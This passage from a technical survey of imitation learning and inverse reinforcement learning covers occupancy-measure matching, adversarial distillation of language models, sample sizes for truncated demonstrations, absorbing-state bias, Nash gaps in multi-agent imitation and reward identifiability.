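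over measures that satisfy the flow equations. The logarithm on the right acts as a reward, which a discriminator can estimate from the two datasets. The other term keeps the learner close to behaviour that the data cover.

Lagrange multipliers appear here too, but they belong to the flow equations. There is one multiplier ν(s) per state, and it acts as a value function. With r = ln(d_E/d_U), the optimal ratio d/d_U is proportional to

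exp( [r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) ν(s′) − ν(s)] / (1+α) )

The method then clones the actions in the dataset, weighting each by this ratio. An action by a poor demonstrator can thus receive a high weight if it leads back to states the expert visits. Chu and colleagues add data from a second environment with different states, actions or dynamics, such as a simulator. Learned mappings between the two environments make the second environment's density ratios usable, and the method works even with only one expert trajectory from the target environment.

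*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) returns to Abbeel and Ng's feature totals. When the reward class contains all weighted sums of features whose weight vector has bounded Euclidean length, the worst-case weights point in the direction of the expert's totals minus the learner's, so a subtraction can replace the discriminator. The method learns the features from data and estimates the learner's totals with successor features, which predict the discounted sum of future features from each state and action. The features describe only states, so a video without action labels can serve as a demonstration. With one demonstration per task, the method's average normalised return over ten control tasks was 16 per cent higher than that of competing methods. Its guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the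 learned features, which excludes rewards for the actions themselves.

| Method | What it matches | Expert data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | totals of chosen features | states | transition model or simulator |
| Linear program | at least the expert's return under each basis reward | returns under the basis rewards | transition model |
| Adversarial imitation | whole measure, by Jensen-Shannon divergence | states and actions | much interaction |
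| OTR | collections of states, by transport cost | states | unlabelled dataset, measure of similarity |
| DemoDICE | whole measure, by reverse KL | states and actions | dataset of mixed quality |
| Jain and colleagues | totals of learned features | states | interaction |

### Matching text

With the text so far as the state, *SequenceMatch* (2023) writes a language model's occupancy measure as

d(s,x) = (1−γ) γ^n P(s followed by x)

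where s is a text of n tokens and x is the next token. *SequenceMatch* also gives the model a backspace action, so that it can delete a token that has taken it away from the kind of text in the data. The same text can then occur at several time steps, and the simple formula no longer holds, but the occupancy measure remains well defined and the model can still match it.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token of the demonstrations, so it is a form of behavioural cloning. Adversarial alternatives can compare individual prefixes and next tokens, or they can treat a whole response as one action and compare complete responses. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the second approach to train a student model on the outputs of a proprietary teacher whose token probabilities were unavailable. A discriminator learned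 to tell the two models' responses apart and supplied the student's reward. The method consistently outperformed fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, and a 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat responses. That evaluation measured quality as judged by another model, so the result does not establish that the two models' response distributions were close.

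The discriminator's reward depends on the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, so it changes whenever the student does. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stabilises the reward by keeping earlier student responses as examples for the discriminator, while the student trains on new ones.

PARED, a method by Wiliński and colleagues, compares responses using only eight features, such as helpfulness and length. Its discriminator is a logistic regression on 44 quantities: the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The discriminator can do no better than chance exactly when each quantity has the same average for the model as for the demonstrations. PARED is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, with the advantage that a person can inspect the weight of each feature.

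In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and the learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Another language model compared the trained models' responses with those of the original Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | From the original model | After supervised fine-tuning |
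|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0 | – |
| Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation, with demonstrations as the preferred responses | 46.9 | 82.0 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |

In this experiment, PARED improved a model that had already cloned the demonstrations, but it did not replace cloning. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning even when it started from the original model, at 64.6 against 57.9 per cent. The results varied with the model. For Gemma 3-4B, PARED after fine-tuning reached 61.8 per cent, while simply maximising the two scores reached 75.9 per cent.

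Closer feature matching does not explain the best results. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the feature distributions of the model and the demonstrations. Training reduced this distance by 69 per cent when it started from the original Qwen model. The runs that started after fine-tuning had the highest win rate, but the distance increased. The judge may have preferred qualities that the eight features capture only partly, or a style that has little to do with the demonstrations.

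A further experiment by Wiliński and colleagues illustrates why adversarial methods keep updating the discriminator. Ho and Ermon's theorem applies to a cost at the saddle point, where the learner's best response is the matching policy. A discriminator trained only against the initial policy gives no such guarantee. When they froze the discriminator after the initial fit, it still rewarded length, and the fine-tuned model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the demonstrations. By then, the discriminator usually rated the model's responses as more expert-like than the expert's own. The win rate was 58.1 per cent, well below that of fine-tuning alone. With regular updates, responses stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8 per cent. When they removed length from the features, the win rate was 83.7 per cent with the frozen discriminator and 84.6 per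 cent with the updated one.

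## What changes when the expert's measure is estimated from a limited number of cut-off demonstrations?

An imitator never observes the expert's occupancy measure d_E. It has M recordings of the expert, each H steps long, and it must estimate d_E from them. The usual estimate counts the expert's visits and discounts them:

d̂(s,a) = (1−γ) (1/M) Σ_m Σ_{t<H} γ^t 1[recording m has state s and action a at step t]

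where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Abbeel and Ng use the same average for feature totals, and Syed and colleagues use it for returns under basis rewards.

The estimate has two errors. The sampling error arises because the M demonstrations are a random sample of the expert's behaviour, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. The truncation bias arises because each demonstration omits everything after step H, which has total weight γ^H, and adding more demonstrations of the same length doesn't reduce it.

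### How many demonstrations, and how long?

Take k features with values between 0 and 1. The discounted total of a feature in one recording lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. For one feature, the probability that the average over M recordings is wrong by more than η is at most 2 exp(−2Mη²(1−γ)²). Adding up these probabilities for all k features and requiring the sum to be at most δ gives

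M ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2η²(1−γ)²)

With this many recordings, all k averages are within η of their expected values with probability at least 1−δ. Truncation lowers each expected value by at most γ^H/(1−γ), so the total error is at most η + γ^H/(1−γ).

Syed and Schapire allow features between −1 and 1, which doubles the range and so quadruples M to 2 ln(2k/δ)/(η(1−γ))², the condition in their theorem. Their η is a third of the permitted error that remains after they subtract truncation and other approximation errors. Abbeel and Ng's condition is 2k ln(2k/δ)/(ε(1−γ))². It has an extra factor of k because they bound the Euclidean distance between feature vectors, and an error of ε/(2√k) in every feature keeps that distance below ε/2. Syed and Schapire believe that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does not need this factor either. If the absolute reward weights sum to at most 1, the error in the return is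 no larger than the largest error in any one feature.

Suppose that γ = 0.9, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the largest possible total is 10, and each total may be wrong by up to 0.5. Longer recordings have less truncation bias, which leaves more of the 0.5 for sampling error.

| Steps H | Truncation bias, at most | Left for sampling error | Recordings M | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.424 | 0.076 | 51,745 | 1,552,350 |
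| 40 | 0.148 | 0.352 | 2,416 | 96,640 |
| 52 | 0.042 | 0.458 | 1,427 | 74,204 |
| 60 | 0.018 | 0.482 | 1,290 | 77,400 |
| 80 | 0.002 | 0.498 | 1,209 | 96,720 |

If every recorded step takes the same effort, the best recording length, H, is 52 steps. If starting a new demonstration takes a lot of extra effort, longer recordings are better, though the number of recordings needed, M, never falls below 1,199. With 28 steps or fewer, the possible bias alone exceeds 0.5, so no number of recordings can give the guarantee. Halving the permitted error and both of its parts quadruples M but adds only about seven steps to H.

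The number of recordings needed to estimate k feature totals grows only with the logarithm of k, so estimating a few totals takes far fewer recordings than estimating the whole measure. When the whole measure is estimated from M recordings, the expected L1 sampling error is at most √(N/M), where N is the number of state-action pairs. For 1,000 pairs, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes 100,000 recordings.

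With few recordings, matching the estimated measure can even lead the learner to take a wrong action in a state that the expert visited. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) shows this for processes in which the state never changes during a run. Suppose there are two states, each run is equally likely to start in either, and the expert always takes a_1. If four of ten recordings happen to start in the first state, the estimate is 0.4 for a_1 in that state and 0.6 for a_1 in the other. The learner's own state occupancies are 0.5 each, whatever it does. If it always takes a_1 in the second state, it can take a_1 in the first with any probability from 0.8 to 1 and still reach the smallest possible L1 distance from the estimate, 0.2. If a_1 earns a reward of 1 and other actions earn nothing, the worst of these policies loses 0.1 of average reward. Behavioural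 cloning avoids this mistake because it divides the estimate for a_1 in the first state by the estimate for the state itself. Both are 0.4, so the error in the state occupancy cancels and the learner takes a_1 with probability 1.

### Stopping at random

The truncation bias disappears if each demonstration stops with probability 1−γ after every step, because the chance of reaching a step then equals that step's discount factor. The undiscounted number of visits to a state-action pair, averaged over demonstrations and multiplied by 1−γ, has expected value d_E(s,a). Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, define their expert data as demonstrations stopped this way. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*,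 assume independent samples from the measure itself, such as the last state-action pair of each stopped demonstration.

The stopped count has a higher variance per demonstration than the discounted total, because it depends on the random stopping time as well as the path. For any given path, the two are equal only on average over stopping times. For the robot's original policy, the expected discounted time on the floor is 0.5, and three ways of estimating it compare as follows.

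| Estimate from one demonstration | Average steps | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total over 8 steps | 8 | 0.12 |
| Plain count up to a random stop | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 if the last state is the floor, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0.75 |

The plain count needs about eight times as many demonstrations as the discounted total for the same accuracy. Its demonstrations are shorter, so it needs only about twice as many steps in total.

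Random stopping does better when the expert shows a feature throughout some runs and never in others. Later steps then repeat the information in the first, so recording them is wasted effort. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality must hold for such experts too. In the example with ten features, it guarantees the same accuracy from 1,199 randomly stopped demonstrations, using only the last step of each. These demonstrations average ten steps, so they require about 12,000 steps in total instead of 74,204.

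Few human demonstrators would agree to stop at a random time, such as halfway through parking a car. A program can instead draw random stopping times after the complete demonstrations have been recorded, but each draw has probability γ^H of falling beyond the end of a recording of length H, which reintroduces the truncation bias.

### Counting every step equally

Many implementations weight every recorded step equally, so they estimate the plain average of the per-step distributions instead of the occupancy measure. The equally weighted and discounted estimates have nearly the same expected value when the distribution over states and actions hardly changes from step to step, as would happen if the robot started at the dock one time in three. They are also close when that distribution settles in far fewer than 1/(1−γ) steps and the recordings are long, because both estimates then approach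 the long-run frequencies.

Estimating the expert's action probabilities is easier. Laroche and colleagues weight each recorded action by its time step:

π̂(a|s) = Σ γ^t 1[state s and action a] / Σ γ^t 1[state s]

where both sums run over all recorded steps. For a stationary expert, this ratio and the unweighted one approach the same probability as the data grow. The unweighted ratio is usually more precise because it makes full use of late steps. With weights γ^t, a long recording is worth only about (1+γ)/(1−γ) equally weighted steps, if we treat steps as independent. That is 19 steps at γ = 0.9 and 4 at γ = 0.6. For an expert with memory, the weights are necessary, as in the looping example.

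*Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) shows that DemoDICE and similar methods mix the two conventions. They train a discriminator on data with every sample counted equally, then search for a policy whose discounted measure matches that data. In general, no such policy exists.

In their example, the expert starts in state s_0 and takes a_1 with probability 0.6, which leads through s_1 to a final state g. Otherwise it takes a_2 and goes directly to g. Each recording has three steps. State g accounts for 7/15 of the recorded pairs, but for 85 per cent of the true measure at γ = 0.9. A learner that minimises the KL divergence from the recorded frequencies therefore takes a_1 too often, because this delays its arrival in g. Their optimality condition gives a_1 a probability of about 0.86 at γ = 0.9 and 0.98 at γ = 0.99. The learner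 recovers the correct 0.6 only at γ = 0.5.

### An ending is not a cut-off

In that example, three steps determine the whole run, because nothing more happens once the agent is in g. An analyst who knows this can fill in the remaining steps, weight each step by γ^t, and get an estimate with no truncation bias at any discount factor.

A recording may stop because the episode ended, as when a walking robot falls or an arm reaches its target, or it may be cut off by a time limit or a full disk. After a true ending at step T, the process stays in an absorbing state forever, and this state has the entire remaining weight γ^T. Treating the ending as a cut-off discards this known weight. After a cut-off, the expert went on acting but the data do not show how, so treating it as an ending adds a visit to the absorbing state that the expert never made.

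Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that adversarial imitation methods mishandled the ends of episodes. The software stops adding up rewards when an episode ends, which is equivalent to giving zero reward at every later step. Zero is neutral only if the other rewards can be positive or negative.

- The reward −ln(1−D), which Ho and Ermon's method uses, is never negative. Ending the episode forgoes further reward, so the learner tries to stay alive.
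- The reward ln D is never positive. Every further step costs something, so the learner tries to end the episode early.
- The reward ln D − ln(1−D) can have either sign. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative and the learner again tends to finish early.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the bias with an expert that goes from s_1 to s_2 and then to a goal, and a learner that goes back from s_2 to s_1 once before finishing. When the discriminator is optimal for these two paths, the reward −ln(1−D) is 0.69 for moving from s_1 to s_2, 1.10 for entering the goal and 0 for going back. At γ = 0.99, the learner's path has a discounted return of 2.44, which is higher than the expert's 1.78.

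The method minimises a divergence between measures that leave out the goal state, where the expert has 98 per cent of its occupancy. If we include the goal state and recompute the best discriminator from the discounted measures, the expert's path earns 70.0 and the detour 69.0.

The correction in Discriminator-Actor-Critic adds an absorbing state after each true ending, marks it with an extra input to the discriminator, and learns its reward as it does for any other state. It does not add this state to recordings that hit a time limit. Each finished episode contributes one absorbing step to the training data, so the data still do not follow the discounted weights. But the learner now receives a reward after an episode ends, and that reward depends on whether the expert's episodes end too.

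The bias helped in some experiments and hurt in others. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator at D = 0.5 for every pair, so the learner used no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at each step. It still reached about a third of the expert's return and outperformed behavioural cloning. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned from its expert. In two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the uncorrected method failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected one learned quickly.

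*DERAIL* (2020) turns this into two diagnostic tasks. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method biased towards ending early does well in the negative task and badly in the positive one, so testing on both reveals the bias.

Later methods handle the absorbing state in different ways:

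- *SQIL* (2019) keeps the reward of zero and reports no sensitivity to it, both in tasks where ending is a failure and in tasks where it is a success. SQIL also gives a reward of zero to the learner's own steps, which may be why ending does not stand out.
- Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, compute the value of the absorbing state directly as r/(1−γ), where r is its reward. Kostrikov and colleagues had found a direct calculation much less stable than learning the value step by step. LS-IQ bounds the learned rewards, which also bounds this value, and it outperformed earlier methods particularly in environments with absorbing states. *RAPID* (2025) uses the same calculation for fast drone flight, where episodes often end at a goal or in a collision.
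- *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a simpler fix for manipulation tasks that end on success. It bounds the learned reward and subtracts the maximum, so that the reward is always negative and the robot has a reason to finish. In a walking task, the same shift would reward falling over early.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that an episode may end in several ways, only some of which complete the task, but a single learned reward for the absorbing state is the same for all of them. For comparing algorithms, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends environments where every episode has the same fixed length, which avoids the problem.

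### Training with a shorter horizon

An offline learner has to estimate the environment's transitions as well as the expert's measure. Errors in the estimated transitions accumulate over time, so Ahn and colleagues train with a discount factor γ′ below the γ that they use for evaluation. With rewards between 0 and R_max, they prove that

|J(π) − J(π_E)| ≤ (2R_max/(1−γ′)) × [ (γ−γ′)/(1−γ) + γ′ε_P/(1−γ′) + ε_π/(1−γ′) ]

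Here ε_P is the average error in the estimated transition probabilities, summed over the learner and the expert, and ε_π is the average difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities. Both are measured in total variation distance. Lowering γ′ increases the part of the bound that comes from training on the wrong objective and reduces the parts that come from estimation errors.

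For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.02 and ε_π = 0, the bound is smallest at γ′ = 0.96, where it is 174, compared with 396 at γ′ = 0.99. Neither number is informative, because no return can exceed 100. With these values of γ and R_max, a shorter horizon lowers the bound only when the bound is already at least 99.5. The bound identifies a plausible trade-off, but experiments are needed to show that shorter horizons help.

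In small random environments, Ahn and colleagues could compute every measure exactly. With one expert trajectory and between 5 and 100 trajectories from a weaker policy, the best discount factor for training was lower than the one used for evaluation, and high discount factors did better with more data.

On simulated locomotion tasks, lowering the discount at first made DemoDICE and a related method worse, because their discriminators count all steps equally, which does not match the discounted measure. Weighting the expert's data by γ^t would fix this but give almost no weight to most of a long recording. Ahn and colleagues instead draw start states from all time steps, with extra weight on step 0, so that the discounted measure from these starts resembles the equally counted data. Drawing them only from the single expert trajectory worked poorly, so they draw from the whole dataset, which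 makes the correction approximate.

With this change, performance was stable for discounts from 0.6 to 0.99. With the large datasets, a shorter horizon had no clear benefit. When the supplementary data was cut to about a tenth of that size, with 40 expert and 80 random trajectories, the best discount was below 0.99 on three of the four tasks. Each result averages only three random seeds. Finding the best discount also required test runs in the environment, which a purely offline learner cannot do.

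### How much data is unavoidable?

In recent theoretical work, Viano et al. and Moulin et al. study how much expert data and how much interaction a learner needs for its return to be within ε of the expert's. They consider discounted processes where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of k known features. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and W is the largest allowed length of the reward's weight vector.

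| Result | Expert data | Interaction with the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Viano and colleagues | k/((1−γ)²ε²) trajectories | k³/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) steps |
| Moulin and colleagues | W²/((1−γ)²ε²) samples | k³/((1−γ)^4.5 ε²) episodes |
| Lower bounds, Moulin and colleagues | W²/((1−γ)²ε²) samples | k/((1−γ)²ε²) episodes |

Halving ε multiplies the required interaction by 16 in the 2024 result and by 4 in the 2025 result. Viano and colleagues had removed an earlier assumption that every policy tried during training explores all directions of the feature space.

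The lower bounds apply when the learner sees only the features of the expert's states and not its actions, as when it learns to drive from a video of the road. The bound on expert data holds even if the learner can interact with the environment without limit. Its proof uses a good state and a bad one, with expert occupancies of about 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε. Telling which state the expert prefers is like telling which way a slightly biased coin leans, and takes about 1/ε² samples. The sample size from Hoeffding's inequality therefore depends on ε and 1−γ in the best possible way for this problem.

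The bound on interaction holds even if the learner knows the expert's state occupancies exactly. It then knows which state is good but has to experiment to find out which actions lead there. If the learner does see the actions of a deterministic expert, behavioural cloning needs no interaction, and the amount of expert data it needs grows only as 1/ε.

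## When does a policy that matches the expert still fail to act as the expert would?

Two stationary policies with equal occupancy measures are guaranteed to act alike only while the transition probabilities, the start distribution and, if several agents act at once, the opponents' behaviour stay the same. A change in any of these can bring the agent into states it never visited before, where the policies may differ.

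### A new start or a new transition

Two robots again start at the dock and always stay there. If they were on the floor, the expert would always try to leave it and the learner would always stay. The table shows what happens at γ = 0.99 when the environment changes but the policies stay fixed.

| Change | Expert's d(dock) | Learner's d(dock) | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
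| The robot starts on the floor one time in 100 | 0.9996 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| The robot always starts on the floor | 0.961 | 0 | 2 |
| A robot that stays at the dock rolls onto the floor one time in 100 | 0.963 | 0.503 | 0.995 |
| A robot that stays at the dock always rolls onto the floor | 0.206 | 0.010 | 1.98 |

If the reward is 1 for each step at the dock, a robot that starts on the floor earns 96.1 under the expert's policy and 0 under the learner's. More demonstrations from the original environment would not have revealed the difference.

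The two policies act alike until the robot first reaches the floor. Suppose the episode stops with probability 1−γ after each step, and let q be the probability that the agent enters a previously unvisited state before the stop. The L1 distance between the new measures is at most 2q. If only the start distribution changes, q is the probability of starting on the floor. If the robot rolls off the dock with probability p at each step, q is γp/(1−γ+γp), or about 0.5 for p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. A 1% chance of reaching the floor therefore matters far more when it applies at every step than when it applies only at the start.

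### Opponents as part of the environment

In a two-player game, fix the second player's policy ν. The first player then faces an ordinary decision process with transition probabilities

P_ν(s′|s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b)

where b is the second player's action. When one player changes policy, the other player's environment changes, even though the rules of the game are the same. An opponent can also choose the change that pays best.

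The Nash gap of a joint policy π is the most that any player i can add to their own return J_i by changing only their own policy π_i:

NashGap(π) = max_i [ max_{π_i′} J_i(π_i′, π_−i) − J_i(π) ]

Here π_−i stands for the policies of all players except i. The gap is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, showed that a learned joint policy can match the experts' occupancy measure exactly and still let a player gain a lot by deviating. They had in mind services such as navigation apps, which recommend routes that drivers are free to ignore. Bergerault and colleagues adapted the construction to discounted games. The version below merges the original's long chains of states into single states. Each player has actions a_1, a_2 and a_3.

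- At the start, the pair (a_2, a_1) leads to a junction. Every other pair leads to the low road.
- At the junction, (a_2, a_1) leads to the high road. Every other pair leads to the low road.
- The high road gives both players a reward of 1 at every step for ever. All other states give 0.

Both experts play a_1 at the start and would play a_3 at the junction. The learned policies play a_1 at the start but would also play a_1 at the junction. Both joint policies follow the low road and never reach the junction, so they have the same occupancy measure.

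The experts are in equilibrium. If the first player goes to the junction, the second plays a_3 there, and the game continues on the low road whatever the first player does. Against the learned policy, the first player can play a_2 at the start and again at the junction. The second player chooses a_1 both times, so they reach the high road at step 2 and the first player gains

γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1−γ)

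At γ = 0.99 this gain is 98.01, and the largest possible return is 100. Bergerault and colleagues also give a reward of 1 at the junction, which raises the gain to γ/(1−γ). But an expert player could then gain γ by visiting the junction, so the experts would not quite be in equilibrium. Tang and colleagues avoid this by using a reward of 0 there.

The learned policy isn't an equilibrium, but this deviation benefits both players because they share the reward. If the second player instead receives the negative of the first player's reward, the experts are still in equilibrium, but the second player loses 98.01 from the same deviation.

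The problem doesn't arise with a single agent in a fixed environment. There, the gain from deviating is the optimal return minus the policy's own return. The optimal return is the same for expert and learner, so equal occupancy measures imply equal gains. But in a game, a player's best achievable return depends on what the others would do in states they have never visited.

Tang and colleagues prove the converse, that two joint policies have the same occupancy measure if the gain from deviating is the same for both under every reward function. They use a shared reward of −1 for one state-action pair and 0 for all others. A deviating player can avoid that pair and earn 0, so the gain equals the joint policy's expected number of visits to the pair.

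### How much does it help if the experts visit every state?

If the experts visit every state, an exact match in the occupancy measure fixes the learned policy everywhere, and the Nash gap is zero. If the match is only close, the gap can still be large. If the game above starts at the junction one time in 1,000, the experts visit every state where actions matter. The junction's occupancy is then 0.00001, and the L1 distance between the two joint measures is 0.00002. With a single agent, that distance could change the return by at most 0.002. In this game, the first player still gains 98.01 by deviating, because a player who deviates can often reach a state that the experts rarely visit.

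Tang and colleagues bound this effect. If the experts' occupancy of every state is at least β, an average action error of ε means an error of at most ε/β in any one state. Over a horizon of H steps, the excess gain from deviating is then of order εuH/β, where u bounds the loss from a single wrong action. The same bound holds for behavioural cloning and for matching the occupancy measure, and they give examples that reach it, so matching loses its usual advantage over cloning. They also note that 1/β can grow exponentially with H.

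In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) replace 1/β with a coefficient C that depends only on the states a rational opponent would seek out. Each player's contribution to C comes from pairing that player's best response to the other's learned policy with the other's expert policy. The contribution is the largest ratio of the state occupancy this pair produces to the experts' own. For two-player zero-sum games, Freihaut and colleagues prove that the Nash gap of behavioural cloning is at most proportional to C/((1−γ)²√N), where N is the number of demonstrations.

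If a best response reaches a state that the experts never visit, C is infinite. Freihaut and colleagues construct a zero-sum game where this happens and no method that learns from a fixed dataset can avoid a gap of order 1/(1−γ), even if it knows the transition probabilities. Knowing them would help in the game with the junction, because a learner could play a_3 at the junction and return to the low road, which the experts used. In Freihaut and colleagues' game, each pair of actions at the corresponding point leads to a different state, so a learner can't tell from the transitions which pairs are safe.

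Freihaut and colleagues also write that, with unlimited data, C approaches the value computed from the experts' policies alone. This can fail when the experts leave some states unvisited. If we add a penalty of 0.1 for entering the junction, every best response to the experts avoids it, so the experts' own coefficient takes its smallest possible value. But the cloning data never include the junction, so the cloned policies choose uniformly at random there. The second player then plays a_1 a third of the time, and the first player can gain about 33 by going to the junction.

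A learner that can query the experts avoids the problem. Tang and colleagues' BLADES queries the experts in the states that each possible deviation reaches, but the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. Freihaut and colleagues' MURMAIL trains an opponent to steer the learner towards states where the learner differs most from the expert, and queries the expert there. It needs a polynomial number of queries, but that number is of order 1/ε⁸ for a Nash gap of ε, so halving ε multiplies it by 256. Another of their algorithms needs only order 1/ε⁴ queries, but it requires an oracle that computes best responses. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) studies both fixed datasets and expert queries in linear Markov games.

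Freihaut and colleagues compared cloning with MURMAIL in the game from their impossibility proof. They varied C by mixing demonstrations from two equilibria. When C was infinite, cloning failed, but MURMAIL still reduced the gap. When C was finite, cloning could reach a small gap with less expert data than MURMAIL.

### Dominant strategies and continuous best responses

Bergerault and colleagues look for games in which cloning is safe without querying the experts. One case is when the experts play a dominant-strategy equilibrium, where each expert's policy is a best response to whatever the others do. A standard example is bidding one's true value in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

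**If n experts play dominant strategies and no player's average cloning error exceeds ε, the Nash gap is at most 2nε/(1−γ)².**

Rewards again lie between −1 and 1. Dominance means that player i's best response to the learned policies is simply the expert policy π_i^E. The gain from deviating is therefore

[J_i(π_i^E, π_−i) − J_i(π^E)] + [J_i(π^E) − J_i(π)]

The joint policies in the first bracket differ for n−1 players, and those in the second differ for all n. By the usual cloning bound, each difference contributes at most ε/(1−γ)², so the total is at most (2n−1)ε/(1−γ)², which Bergerault and colleagues round up to 2nε/(1−γ)². For two players at γ = 0.9, the rounded bound is 400ε. The gap cannot exceed 20, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05.

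For other games, they define a function δ(ε) that limits how far a player's best response can move, on average over the experts' states, when the other players' policies move by at most ε. The bound becomes

NashGap(π) ≤ [2nε + δ(ε)] / (1−γ)²

Dominant strategies have δ = 0. The bound is useless when δ = 2, but no smaller δ holds for all games in which the experts visit every state. The definition uses the best response that moves furthest, so a harmless tie between two actions can make δ large. The proof would also work with the best response that moves least, because all best responses earn the same return.

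Bergerault and colleagues tested the bound in a game of tag on a two-by-three grid, with γ = 0.8. One player chases the other, and they swap roles when they collide. The rewards penalise the chaser and any attempt to leave the grid. The researchers computed an equilibrium for players who also value randomness in their actions, then added noise to it at 400 levels to simulate cloning errors. They estimated each cloning error from 2,000 episodes and computed the best responses by value iteration.

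Both δ and the Nash gap tended to rise with the cloning error, and the gap stayed below the bound. But the bound is loose here. At γ = 0.8 it equals 25(4ε + δ), while the gap cannot exceed 10 for rewards between −1 and 1. In a further test with 250 noisy policies, δ tended to be smaller when the players valued randomness more. Bergerault and colleagues caution that a smaller δ need not mean a smaller gap in a particular game. Players who value randomness take every action with positive probability, so the experiment doesn't test what happens in states that experts never reach.

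Unlike Freihaut and colleagues' bound, this one can stay finite when a deviation leads to unvisited states. But computing either C or δ requires knowledge of the game that demonstrations alone don't provide. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even when the whole game is known.

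### Would recovering the reward help?

A reward function covers every state, so an agent that knew the expert's reward could work out what to do after a change of environment. But many rewards explain the same demonstrations. The robot that always stays at the dock is optimal under a reward of 1 for each step at the dock, and also under a reward of 1 for each time it stays put. If the robot is on the floor, it should leave under the first reward but stay under the second. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore still leaves the expert's behaviour on the floor ambiguous, because the demonstrations don't determine which reward the expert has.

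Some ambiguity remains even if the expert visits every state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies experts who maximise the reward plus λ times the entropy of their actions at each step.

**For any function v of the state, the expert's policy π is optimal under the reward r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′), and v is then the expert's value function.**

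These are the only rewards that explain the policy, so the demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined. The terms in v shift reward between earlier and later steps, which doesn't change the best policy as long as the transitions stay the same. With v = 0, the reward is λ ln π(a|s), the negative of the costs that restated the robot's policy earlier. π is optimal under this reward for any transition probabilities, so an agent trained on this reward in a new environment would copy the old policy.

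Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity. The same reward must satisfy the formula for both experts, each with its own unknown value function. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) sets the two expressions equal, which gives a system of linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Adding a constant to the reward never changes the best policy, so one degree of freedom always remains, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the system has rank 2|S|−1.

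Two experts in the same environment with different discount factors can also be enough if the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank |S|−1. The warehouse robot meets this condition because it has two states, and staying and moving lead to different next states, so the matrix of differences has rank 1.

No number of experts is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the actions. A commuter's choice of umbrella doesn't show whether they like rain, because the choice doesn't affect the weather. This ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore require only that every reward that fits the observed experts give an optimal policy in a new environment. They prove that this holds exactly when observing an expert in the new environment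 would not narrow down the reward, and they give a rank test for this condition.

| Environment | What varied between experts | Reward identified up to a constant? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random processes, 18 states | transitions | yes, in all 100 | any transitions |
| Grid, 100 states | noise in movement, or discount factor | yes | any transitions |
| Windy grid, 400 states | distribution of the wind | no | other wind distributions, after four experts |
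| Model of a firm's investment, 400 states | size of productivity shocks | no | a third size of shock |

In the investment model, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales and the cost of investment, they could identify it exactly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner who can freely choose the environments can find a reward on |S| states to within ε using only on the order of log(|S|/ε) environments.

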